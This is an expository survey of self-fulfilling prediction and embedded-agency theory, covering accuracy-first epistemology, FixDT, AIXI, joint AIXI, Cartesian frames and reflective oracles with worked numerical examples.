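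Caie later made a similar objection to an argument based on calibration. Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* that Bas van Fraassen had derived the laws of probability from the principle that it is irrational to hold credences if one can know in advance that they could not be calibrated. Caie used a sentence about Annie's credence to argue that this principle also has unwelcome results.

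Campbell-Moore suggests that Annie should judge other credences from the perspective of those she already has. Suppose she has 0.5 for the sentence and 0.5 for its negation. Judged by these credences, keeping them has an expected error of 0.5, while lowering the second to 0 has an expected error of (0.25 + 1.25)/2 = 0.75. She therefore has no reason to violate the laws of probability by making that change. But the test doesn't determine which credences she should have, because 0.75 and 0.25 would also pass if she already had them, even though they make the sentence false.

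Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgement about such a sentence. Logical induction, a theory of reasoning with limited computing power, instead gives each such sentence a probability, which settles close to the threshold in the sentence.

### Fitting the world or improving it

Konek and Levinstein think Greaves's puzzles come from confusing how well Emily's credences fit the world with how much accuracy she produced by adopting them.

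Konek and Levinstein explain the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list won't correct it. But if the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, her record is wrong. Konek and Levinstein say beliefs are like the detective's record. A belief is good because it fits the world, and it is no better for having changed the world to fit it.

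On their test, a person's credences are irrational if, knowing what they are and how they affect the chances, she would estimate that other credences fit the world better. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe and disbelieves in the child in front of her, despite conclusive evidence that the child is there. She knows that the ten other children will come out. Given the way the world now is, she would be more accurate if she also believed in the child in front of her. She therefore fails the test, even though changing her mind would make it uncertain again whether the ten will come out.

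This is the distinction that Perdomo and colleagues drew for retrained predictors. The credences that pass the test are *performatively stable*, and those that produce the most accuracy are *performatively optimal*:

| Case | Stable credences | Optimal credences |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | Any | 0 or 1 |
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imps | 1 for the child on the grass, 0.5 for each of the others | 0 for the child on the grass, 1 for each of the others |

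Konek and Levinstein hold that only the stable credences are epistemically rational. They regard producing accuracy as a practical project like any other. Someone could make her beliefs more accurate by reading her sister's diary or building the Large Hadron Collider, but nobody would call her beliefs irrational because she did neither.

This gives the intuitive answer for Imps, but it requires Emily to hold credences with a total expected error of 2.5 when she knows that others would have had an error of 1. The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that a theory which requires this can hardly justify its rules as good ways to become accurate. Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy. Someone who wants to give his partner what she desires for her birthday could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill would match the gift to her desires better than careful attention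 to her wishes would, but careful attention is still the right way to choose a gift. They say that rational beliefs are likewise a means to accuracy only by conforming to the world.

The reply explains why the bribe seems wrong, but it gives up the simple picture of accuracy as a goal that beliefs should promote. Carr (2019) argues that the accuracy arguments for the laws of probability and for the usual rules of learning from evidence succeed only in theories that don't judge beliefs by their consequences. Konek and Levinstein still call their theory consequentialist, because in it the goodness of a state of belief determines whether it is right to be in that state. Part of this dispute is about the word "consequentialist". Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also think that philosophers have been pursuing two different projects under one name, and that confusing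 them causes trouble.

The test sometimes rules out every credence. In a modified version of Promotion, Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise. Like the lamp box, he makes every forecast wrong, although Alice never announces hers. Konek and Levinstein accept that she will be irrational whatever she believes, and blame the world for putting her in that position.

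They also give Bob no basis for choosing between being certain of success and being certain of failure. Both are equally rational by their standard, but of the two, only certainty of success gets him across the chasm.

### Choosing among the beliefs that would come true

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, was designed for choices like Bob's. Abram Demski sets out the theory in *FixDT* (2023) and credits several colleagues with the ideas. The name comes from Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski.

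An ordinary Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over possible worlds. The FixDT agent starts instead with a function b, which takes any distribution p the agent might adopt and returns the distribution the agent thinks would then be correct. If the agent's beliefs make no difference to anything, b returns the same distribution for every p, and that distribution is an ordinary prior.

The agent then has to satisfy two constraints:

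- *Epistemic:* b(p) = p, so the agent can adopt only beliefs that would still be correct once it held them.
- *Instrumental:* among the distributions that meet the first constraint, the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

For Bob, b(p) = p for every credence p, so he can choose any credence and should be certain that he will succeed. Alice can choose only 0.5, however much she wants the promotion. Emily can't take the bribe, even if she wants only accuracy, because believing that there is no child in front of her isn't a fixed point.

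In the bank-run example, a newspaper editor who followed FixDT and wanted to avoid a run would print the lowest of the three correct forecasts.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point if b is continuous and the set of available distributions is convex and compact, as it is when there are finitely many outcomes. Because b describes what the agent thinks about itself, it can be continuous even when the world responds with a jump, as Annie's sentence and Alice's modified boss both do. Demski suggests treating continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. If Alice can't tell a credence of 0.49 from one of 0.51, her b might fall smoothly from 1 to 0 between them, which would give it a fixed point at 0.5.

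Another option is to let b return a set of distributions at a jump, and to count p as a fixed point if it belongs to the set b(p). Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, guarantees that such a point exists if each set is convex and non-empty and the graph of b contains all its limit points. For Alice, b would return every probability from 0 to 1 at a credence of 0.5. That set includes 0.5, so 0.5 is a fixed point. Under either method, her boss still refuses to promote her at a credence of exactly 0.5, so she meets the constraint only because her model of him is slightly wrong.

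### Actions as beliefs that come true

Demski hoped that FixDT could replace the usual idea of an action. Suppose a robot's designers wire its motor to run with whatever probability the robot assigns to the motor running. The robot can then start the motor by believing that it will start. The designers don't have to give the robot a list of actions, because its actions are just the parts of the world that follow its beliefs. This would suit an embedded agent, which has no fixed output channel.

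But the robot has to find out which parts of the world those are, and Demski doubts that it can in general. The robot observes only whether the motor ran, never the probability that it would. Worse, a false theory can keep the robot from finding a good fixed point, and the robot may never see evidence against that theory.

Bob's chasm gives a simple example. Suppose he gives 90% weight to the truth, that his chance of success equals his confidence, and 10% to the theory that it is only half his confidence. His overall estimate of his chance is then

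b(p) = 0.9p + 0.1(p/2) = 0.95p.

The only fixed point is 0, so Bob has to believe that he will fail. If he jumps, he fails, and he learns nothing because both theories predicted this. A single jump with complete confidence would probably have raised his opinion of the true theory, since the other gives him only an even chance. But the epistemic constraint forbids complete confidence, because b(1) is 0.95 rather than 1.

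One reader thought this was nothing to worry about. If doing a handstand under a full moon would bring about utopia, they argued, nobody would discover that either, and we don't blame decision theory for it. Demski agreed that the cases were similar and said that the difficulty might be just the way things are. But he saw a further obstacle for FixDT. Someone curious about the handstand could try it, but an agent that keeps to the epistemic constraint can't confirm by experiment a fixed point that it doesn't already believe in, because it would first have to adopt a belief that it thinks is wrong.

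The reader answered that the agent could learn from nearby fixed points and change its mind about the one it had missed. This would work only if the agent already believed in some other fixed points, and Bob believes in none except 0.

### Keeping only the fixed points that attract

A robot has better prospects if its motor exaggerates its expectations. Suppose that when the robot gives the motor a probability x of running, the true probability is

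f(x) = 1/2 + (1/2)∛(2x − 1).

If the robot expects the motor to run with probability 0.6, the motor then runs with probability 0.79, so the evidence favours theories that push the robot's belief further towards 1. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1, but 0 and 1 attract nearby beliefs while 0.5 repels them. Demski concluded that an agent might be able to learn the attracting fixed points, even if it can't learn the rest.

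He found this disappointing, because forecasts may move toward terrible points and away from wonderful ones. He imagines a news network that reports honestly on how many banks will collapse. There are always about 5% more bank runs than it forecasts, so its reporters keep raising their numbers and the runs keep increasing. A forecast of no runs would be correct, but any small departure from it grows. The network could lower its forecasts by 10%, but they would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers might learn to add the 10% back.

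In a review of *FixDT*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy didn't see why keeping only the attracting points would be so bad. She also noted that the theory didn't cover repeated choices, which it would have to do before anyone could prove that an agent learns, and she sketched a version that did. Her agent watches two systems, which we can picture as lamps. It believes that one lamp's chance of lighting depends on the agent's own expectations through the cube-root formula and that the other's is always 50%, but it doesn't know which lamp is which.

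At first the agent gives each possibility a weight of one half. If it wants both lamps on, then at the best fixed point it expects each to light with a probability of about 0.68. The lamp it controls then lights about 85% of the time and the other only 50%, so the agent can soon tell from the record which lamp it controls. Once the correct theory has a weight of 90%, the agent can expect its own lamp to light with a probability of 0.93, while the true probability is 0.97. As the remaining doubt disappears, both probabilities approach 1.

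With a motor that damps expectations, the method fails. If Kosoy's agent believes that the lamp it controls follows

f(x) = 1/2 + (1/2)(2x − 1)³,

then 0.5 attracts and 0 and 1 repel. As long as the agent has any doubt about which lamp it controls, 0.5 is the only fixed point for either of them. It has nothing to choose, both lamps light half the time, and the record never tells it which one it could have controlled. Designers could avoid this by building motors that exaggerate, but an agent can't ask the same of voters, banks or its own nerves.

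Kosoy's sketch covers only two theories, one of which is true. A full version for repeated choices would need theories that specify how each step depends on the agent's beliefs and on everything that has happened so far, and a way to choose a fixed point for the whole future at once. It would also need a proof that the agent's weights shift to the right theory when there are many more to choose from. Demski adds that the world might react to the function b itself instead of the credences the agent picks with it. A mind-reader who knew why Bob was confident might treat him differently from someone who was confident for another reason. The agent would then need another function to describe how the world responds to b, and the world could react to that function too.

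## AIXI, a universal predictor placed outside its world

Kosoy's agent had two theories about its lamps, one of them true. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that starts with every theory a computer could run. His method, *Solomonoff induction*, predicts the next symbol in a sequence, such as a daily record with a 1 if a lamp lit and a 0 if it didn't.

The predictor models the record as the output of a universal computer, one that can run any program, with each bit of the program chosen by a coin toss. A program of ℓ bits then has a probability of 2^(−ℓ), so short programs start with more weight than long ones. Some programs toss further coins as they run, which lets them imitate random sources. As the record grows, each program loses weight according to how badly it predicted the record, and the forecast is the weighted average of what the programs predict next.

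A small version has three programs. A always prints 1, B alternates between 1 and 0, and C tosses a fair coin for each symbol. Their starting weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and B is the true source.

| Record so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Next symbol | Forecast probability of that symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.357 |
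| 1 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.944 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1 | 0.971 |

The predictor makes one bad forecast, while A still has most of the weight, and then recovers. The product of the forecasts in the last column is the probability the predictor assigned to the whole record. It can't fall below 1/4, because B alone contributes that much. If the forecasts kept going wrong, the product would shrink towards zero, so they have to improve.

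The full version works for the same reason. If ξ is the mixture, ν is any hypothesis in it and w is that hypothesis's starting weight, then for every record x

ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x).

This property is called *dominance*. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the record exactly. Its weight is 2^(−100), so under the logarithmic score the predictor's total penalty is at most 100 bits, however long the record becomes. Each time the predictor gives the right symbol a probability of one half or less, it adds at least one bit to the penalty, so this can happen at most 100 times. For a random source, dominance limits the expected extra penalty in the same way, and the forecasts approach the true probabilities.

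The predictor is sure to learn the source only if the source is in its *hypothesis class*, the set of hypotheses it gives some weight. This condition is called *realizability*, or a *grain of truth*. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without it, the predictor's total penalty still can't be much worse than any computable rival's, but its probabilities may not be calibrated.

No computer could run this predictor. If one could, a lamp box could run the predictor too and always do whatever the predictor rated less likely. The predictor would then never learn to predict the box, although the box would be a computable source and the predictor is supposed to learn every such source. A computer can only approximate the mixture, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that reproduce the record.

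### Adding actions

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is this predictor with actions added. At each step k it sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. Its hypotheses are programs that read its actions and return observations and rewards. It chooses the action a_k that maximises

Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum covers every program q that would return these observations and rewards in response to these actions. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step m. The other sums average over what the world might return, and the maxima encode the assumption that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step.

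A forecast can be one of these actions. Suppose AIXI announces a whole percentage for each start-up and its reward is the Brier score. The investors' response to each announcement is part of the program that AIXI is trying to identify, so AIXI can learn the response function. But it will use what it learns to maximise its score. If it had the less famous analyst's influence, it would announce 67% or 68%, although the correct forecast is 60%. A Cartesian agent can therefore cope with a world that reacts to its forecasts, provided the forecasts reach the world only through its output channel.

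AIXI may also fail to learn what effects other forecasts would have. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of other actions. The paper also cites Laurent Orseau's proof that in some computable environments AIXI never comes to act optimally. If AIXI settles on one announcement early, it may never find out how investors would have responded to a different one.

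### The anvil

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input. None of these programs contains the computation that chooses the actions, so AIXI has no hypothesis in which the world changes how it chooses.

Yudkowsky thought AIXI would for this reason eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", according to *Anvil Problem*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum.

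If AIXI somehow runs on a computer inside a robot's head, a good model of the robot's surroundings will predict what its cameras show as the anvil falls, and even the readings of a sensor pointed at the robot's memory chips. But *The Problem with AIXI* argues that these predictions won't make AIXI doubt that its memories will survive. AIXI's formula takes the record of past actions and percepts as given, and it assumes that AIXI will keep making perfect choices forever.

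Hutter suggested having a person watch AIXI and control its rewards. If AIXI began to lift the anvil, the person could lower its reward. This might work well for dangers the person recognises in time. AIXI would learn that lifting anvils leads to less reward, but not that its computer is fragile, so it could still damage itself in a way nobody had thought to punish.

However, the argument doesn't show that AIXI will drop the anvil. AIXI gives some weight to programs that return no reward after a certain action, or stop returning anything, and these come close to describing its death. That weight might or might not be large enough to make AIXI cautious before its first accident, which it may not survive to learn from.

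The boundary also comes from a difference in computing power, because AIXI is uncomputable but its hypotheses are computer programs. AIXI can learn to predict a lamp box that reads its announcements, because such a box is a simple program. A box that worked out AIXI's announcements for itself would need to be as powerful as AIXI, so no hypothesis describes it. The same is true of a second AIXI trading in the same market. A world that contains AIXI is therefore outside AIXI's hypothesis class, and the learning guarantee doesn't apply to it.

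Demski and Garrabrant worry less that the real world might be uncomputable than that AIXI has to be much bigger than the world it learns about.

### Joint AIXI

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct way to put AIXI's actions into its hypotheses. They write the history as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation and its reward, and use Solomonoff's mixture to predict the whole sequence. The resulting agent, *joint AIXI*, still chooses the action with the best expected reward, but calculates that expectation from this mixture. Other researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail, but hadn't proved it.

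Joint AIXI's hypotheses gain weight by predicting its actions correctly, so each action counts as evidence about the world. Suppose a robot has two hypotheses with equal weight. In the dry hypothesis, it takes its umbrella with probability 0.1 and it never rains. In the wet one, it takes its umbrella with probability 0.9 and it always rains. If the robot takes the umbrella, the wet hypothesis predicted this better, and its weight rises to

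(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the robot leaves the umbrella at home, the same calculation gives a 0.1 chance of rain. A joint AIXI that earned more reward on dry days would therefore leave its umbrella at home, because doing so lowers its estimate of the chance of rain. Ordinary AIXI would estimate the chance at 0.5 in both cases, because its hypotheses take actions as inputs and are not weighted by how well they predict them. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI's reasoning as a kind of *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what taking it would indicate about the world.

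Joint AIXI can also mispredict its own actions. It assigns probabilities to its next action but then takes the action that maximises expected reward, and the mixture may contain no hypothesis that describes this choice. Because it is hard to guarantee anything about such actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. They ask whether joint AIXI would at least learn to predict the percepts.

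### Failing to learn a copy

Their test uses a simple world in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward that follows is a copy of the action. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because a short program that copies the action predicts every reward correctly.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn it. Wyeth and Hutter rely on a theorem from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). For some sequences of actions, the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the correct copy keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1, however long the sequence goes on.

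The difficulty comes from having to predict the actions as well. One hypothesis is that the actions are coin tosses and the rewards copy them. It predicts every reward correctly but gives each action a probability of only one half, so its weight before rescaling falls by a factor of 2^100 in 100 rounds. Hypotheses that predicted more of the actions can outweigh it, even if they will mispredict the next reward. Dominance still limits the total penalty, but only for actions and rewards combined, so good predictions of the actions can make up for any number of bad predictions of the rewards.

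This happens only with unusual sequences of actions. No computer program can generate one, because the mixture would then learn the whole sequence, including the rewards. A fair coin almost certainly wouldn't either, because the hypothesis of coin tosses and copies would then be true.

*Normalisation* repairs the failure in this world. Some programs print for a while and then get stuck, so the mixture gives some probability to the sequence ending, and its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if the mixture gives 0.60 to the correct copy and 0.01 to the other symbol, the normalised probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02.

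Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor eventually learns any symbols that a program can always predict from earlier symbols, even if the other symbols are arbitrary. The program must be able to determine which symbols it will predict. So in the copying world, most of the probability that joint AIXI does not assign to the correct reward goes to the possibility that the sequence ends, and hardly any goes to the wrong reward.

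Wyeth and Hutter use this theorem to show that a normalised joint AIXI learns to predict any computable, deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. They think the result probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. If they are right, normalisation wouldn't guarantee that joint AIXI learns the probability of a jam on the ring road.

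They also describe a compromise in which hypotheses may cover actions and percepts together, but gain or lose weight only for how well they predict percepts. Taking the umbrella would then leave both weights at 0.5. This mixture dominates the one that ordinary AIXI uses, so it learns the copying rule whatever the actions are.

The failure might never occur, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose one of the troublesome sequences. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. They also discuss Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy.

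### An agent made of bits

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions but still chooses them by a calculation outside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, moved the calculation into the world in two steps. First they let the world store and rewrite the agent's program and memory, while a separate machine with unlimited computing power ran the program. Then they had the world run the program too, so the agent had only as much time and memory as the world provided.

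If the world can read the agent's program, then for any agent there is a world that never rewards it but always rewards every other agent. The first step therefore rules out an agent that eventually does as well as all others in every world.

After the second step, the theory no longer needs separate actions and observations. The agent is a string of bits π_1, no longer than some fixed limit, that a designer places in the world at the start. The best agent is the string with the highest value V, where

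V(π_<t) = Σ(π_t) ρ(π_t | π_<t) · [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)].

Here ρ gives the probability of each next state of the bits, given all earlier states, u assigns a value to each history, and γ_t is the weight given to time t.

As an example, Orseau and Ring use a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern that they call its heart, and u is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders, this world's version of the anvil, can come in from elsewhere on the grid and destroy the heart. A ten-by-ten square has 2^100 possible starting patterns, about 10^30. The best is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it is likely to be one that can avoid or withstand gliders.

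However, somebody has to compare all these patterns, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that only the programmers who set the initial bits make a genuine choice. Their approach also avoids the problem of self-reference, because the best pattern reasons about itself only if that works better. Demski and Garrabrant object that, although the agent is now inside the world, this approach defines intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer who thinks about the world from outside.

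Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theory is useful, because it assumes so little about the agent. Orseau had already replied to a similar criticism in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Some people worried that treating an agent as any block of bits lost the essential point that agents handle inputs and outputs. He answered that his framework can describe stones too, and that the real world is like this.

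To use this theory to build a forecaster, the designer could reserve some cells as a display and let u be the Brier score of the displayed probability for some later event on the grid. But the pattern with the highest value might be one that makes the event certain and then forecasts it, as the project manager did by ruining her project. The designer would also need to know ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that we have little insight into the ρ of our universe. A designer who knew ρ and had enough computing power to compare all the patterns could calculate the event's probability directly.

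### One set of worlds, many tables

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) keeps the boundary but allows it to move. A *Cartesian frame* is a table with a row for each option the agent has and a column for each way the environment could be. Each entry is the world that results from that option in that environment. The same worlds can fill many different tables, each dividing them into agent and environment differently.

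Suppose a forecaster announces "on" or "off", and a lamp then lights or stays dark. There are four possible worlds, and one way to arrange them is this:

| | Lamp lights regardless | Lamp stays dark regardless |
|---|---|---|
| She announces "on" | "on", lit | "on", dark |
| She announces "off" | "off", lit | "off", dark |

Here are the same four worlds in a different table:

| | Lamp follows the forecast | Lamp does the opposite |
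|---|---|---|
| She announces "on" | "on", lit | "on", dark |
| She announces "off" | "off", dark | "off", lit |

Suppose she announced "on" and the lamp lit. To see what would have happened if she had announced "off", we move down the column. In the first table the lamp would still have lit, so she is a spectator, but in the second it would have stayed dark. Both tables contain the same four worlds, so we need the columns, not just a list of possible worlds, to see how the lamp responds to forecasts.

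Garrabrant and colleagues define operations that turn one table into another. A trader who controls both the announcement and the lamp has a table with four rows and one column. *Externalising* her control of the lamp gives it to the environment, which can respond to the two announcements in four ways. These are the four columns of the two tables above, so the new table has two rows and four columns. Another operation, *assuming*, removes columns. Assuming that the lamp ignores the forecast, as McCarthy does about the forecaster, deletes two columns and leaves the spectator's table.

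We can also describe the worlds in less detail, for example by recording only whether the forecast was right. The rows of the first table then become "right, wrong" and "wrong, right", and both rows of the second become "right, wrong". Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as a single option, so the forecaster in the second table has no choice that affects its accuracy.

A frame has an entry for every row, including actions the agent is certain not to take. This avoids the 0/0 in the five-and-ten-dollar example, but only because whoever made the table has already filled in what would happen.

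The tables also contain no probabilities. We could give the forecaster a row for each probability she might announce and a column for each possible response function, but she could not use the theory to work out how likely each column is or to learn which one is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities over environments to future work.

Solomonoff's mixture gives a predictor outside the world a starting weight for each hypothesis and a way to revise those weights as evidence comes in. Neither theory does this for a forecaster inside the world, because the designer has to supply the probabilities in Orseau and Ring's theory, and Cartesian frames don't yet include any.

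## Predictors that count themselves among their hypotheses

AIXI cannot learn to predict a second AIXI trading in the same market, because all its hypotheses are computer programs and no program can do what AIXI does. Adding more hypotheses doesn't obviously help, because a predictor that averages over a larger class usually needs more computing power than any member of that class, so it falls outside the class too. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of hypotheses that contains the predictors and agents built on it.

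The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this problem in 1993 for players in a repeated game. They proved that play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing her strategy alone, if each player knows the game, acts optimally given her beliefs, and gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. The last condition is hard to meet, because those strategies depend on what the others believe about her.

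*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that contains the best replies to its own members. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. If a player expects her opponent to defect from round 20, her best reply may be to defect from round 19, which is also in the class. The class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After both players have defected, the best reply to tit-for-tat can be to cooperate again first, and no strategy in the class does that.

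We could add the missing strategy to the class as well. Her opponent would then have another possibility to consider, so his best strategy might become one outside the class, and adding that one could change hers again. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues conclude in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that the class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best strategies for players who believe in it.

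### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

Suppose two programs play matching pennies, in which one wins if both show the same side of a coin and the other wins if the sides differ. Each program can read the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) solve this problem in *Reflective Oracles* with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. The best-known oracle determines whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop. A program that consults it can predict ordinary programs, but not programs that consult the same oracle. A program with a stronger oracle could predict those, but not programs that consult the stronger oracle. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that,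 at every such level, a universal predictor is not among its own hypotheses.

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that consult that very oracle. Each question names a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle has to follow three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.
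- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random.

Now take a program that asks the oracle whether the program's own output will be 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

If 1 − a is greater than 0.5, the oracle must always answer yes. Then a is 1, and the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − a is less than 0.5, the oracle must always answer no. Then a is 0, and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. So 1 − a must be exactly 0.5. Both the oracle's answer and the program's output are then fair coin tosses, which the third rule allows.

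An oracle that revealed exact probabilities could not exist. A program could query it for the program's own probability of outputting 1, then output 1 if that number was 0.5 or less and 0 otherwise, so no number would be correct. Yes-or-no questions still let a program get close. It can check whether the probability is above 0.5, then above 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range of about a thousandth. But if a question uses the exact probability as its threshold, the answer may be random, so the program can't distinguish that value from one slightly higher or lower.

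It isn't obvious that an oracle can answer every question consistently, because changing one answer changes what some programs do, and therefore what other answers have to be. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists using a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also gave a fixed point in the example of Alice and her modified boss.

Suppose we guess how likely the oracle is to answer yes to each question, and how likely each program is to output 1. The guess determines which answers the rules allow and what each program would do after receiving them. A reflective oracle is a guess whose probabilities are consistent with those results. The theorem applies because the third rule allows any probability between 0 and 1 at the point where the answer would otherwise jump from no to yes. The oracle's fixed point is exact because the oracle really does toss coins,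 whereas Alice met her fixed-point condition only because her model of her boss was slightly wrong.

### Several oracles, several outcomes

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₁ and u₀ be the values of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1, in a world that may contain other agents with the same oracle. The agent sets up a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

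and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 0.5. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If they are worth the same, the probability is exactly 0.5, and the oracle may choose for the agent at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Game theory normally lists the players separately from the rest of the world. These agents don't need that separation, because they model each other the same way they model anything else in the world.

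Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it, so when a game has several equilibria, the outcome depends on the oracle. Suppose two depositors each withdraw their money if the oracle answers that the other is more likely than not to withdraw. An oracle that answers yes about both causes a bank run, and one that answers no about both prevents it. An oracle that tosses a fair coin for each depositor is also consistent. The theory gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes rather than another, as with the newspaper that had three correct forecasts of a bank run.

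### A predictor in its own class

Solomonoff's predictor averages the predictions of all computer programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. Its reflective version does the same with programs that can toss coins and consult a reflective oracle. Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor described this version in 2015, and Leike and colleagues used it to solve the grain-of-truth problem.

Some of these programs may never finish, so their output probabilities can sum to less than 1. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats it as if it output 1 with a definite probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A program that consults the oracle can then compute the whole weighted average, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. It will learn any source in the class, including a world that contains other predictors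 like itself.

Such a world can even contain a lamp box that uses the oracle to find out whether the predictor gives the lamp more than a 50% chance of lighting, and then does the opposite. Unlike a box that did this to Solomonoff's original predictor, this box is in the reflective predictor's own class, so the forecasts must approach the lamp's true probability. They can do so only if they eventually settle at exactly 0.5, where the oracle answers at random and the lamp lights about half the time.

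This does not help a forecaster who has to print a number for the box to read, because the lamp will still do the opposite of what she prints.

AIXI can belong to its own class in the same way. An ordinary program can't always work out which of two actions is better, because if their values are equal it may calculate more and more decimal places without ever finding a difference. The reflective oracle can break such a tie at random. Leike and colleagues therefore obtain a class that contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategy for every reasonable set of starting weights over the class.

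No program can reproduce a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is *limit computable*. This means that some program can keep revising its answer to each question so that the answer eventually comes as close to the right one as we like. We can stop the program at any time and use its current answer, but we can't know how close that answer is.

Their program lists all possible questions in order. At stage k it takes the first k questions and gives each a probability of yes, rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the answers have broken any rules so far. If they haven't, it moves on to stage k + 1, and if it gets stuck, it goes back and revises earlier answers. At stage ten, there are about 10^30 ways to answer the ten questions. The program doesn't have to try them all, but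 it is still impractical for real forecasting.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that the reflective version of AIXI is, perhaps surprisingly, easier to approximate in principle than anyone has shown the original to be. The exception is when the original only has to choose nearly optimal actions.

### When accurate predictions lead to poor play

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that agents will play well if they don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example of two agents playing matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first agent, who wins when the coins match, keeps repeating heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads. The first therefore wins two rounds in three, although it could win every round by always showing heads. The second could also win every round by showing the opposite of the first agent's pattern.

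Neither agent changes its routine, because each started out almost certain that any departure from it would end all rewards forever. Both assign some probability to the true hypothesis and learn to predict what they will observe if they carry on as before, but they never test the belief that keeps them from changing.

*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. It therefore sometimes tries actions that look worse on average across its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses Thompson sampling, play approaches a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if no agent knows the rules at the start. The agents may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

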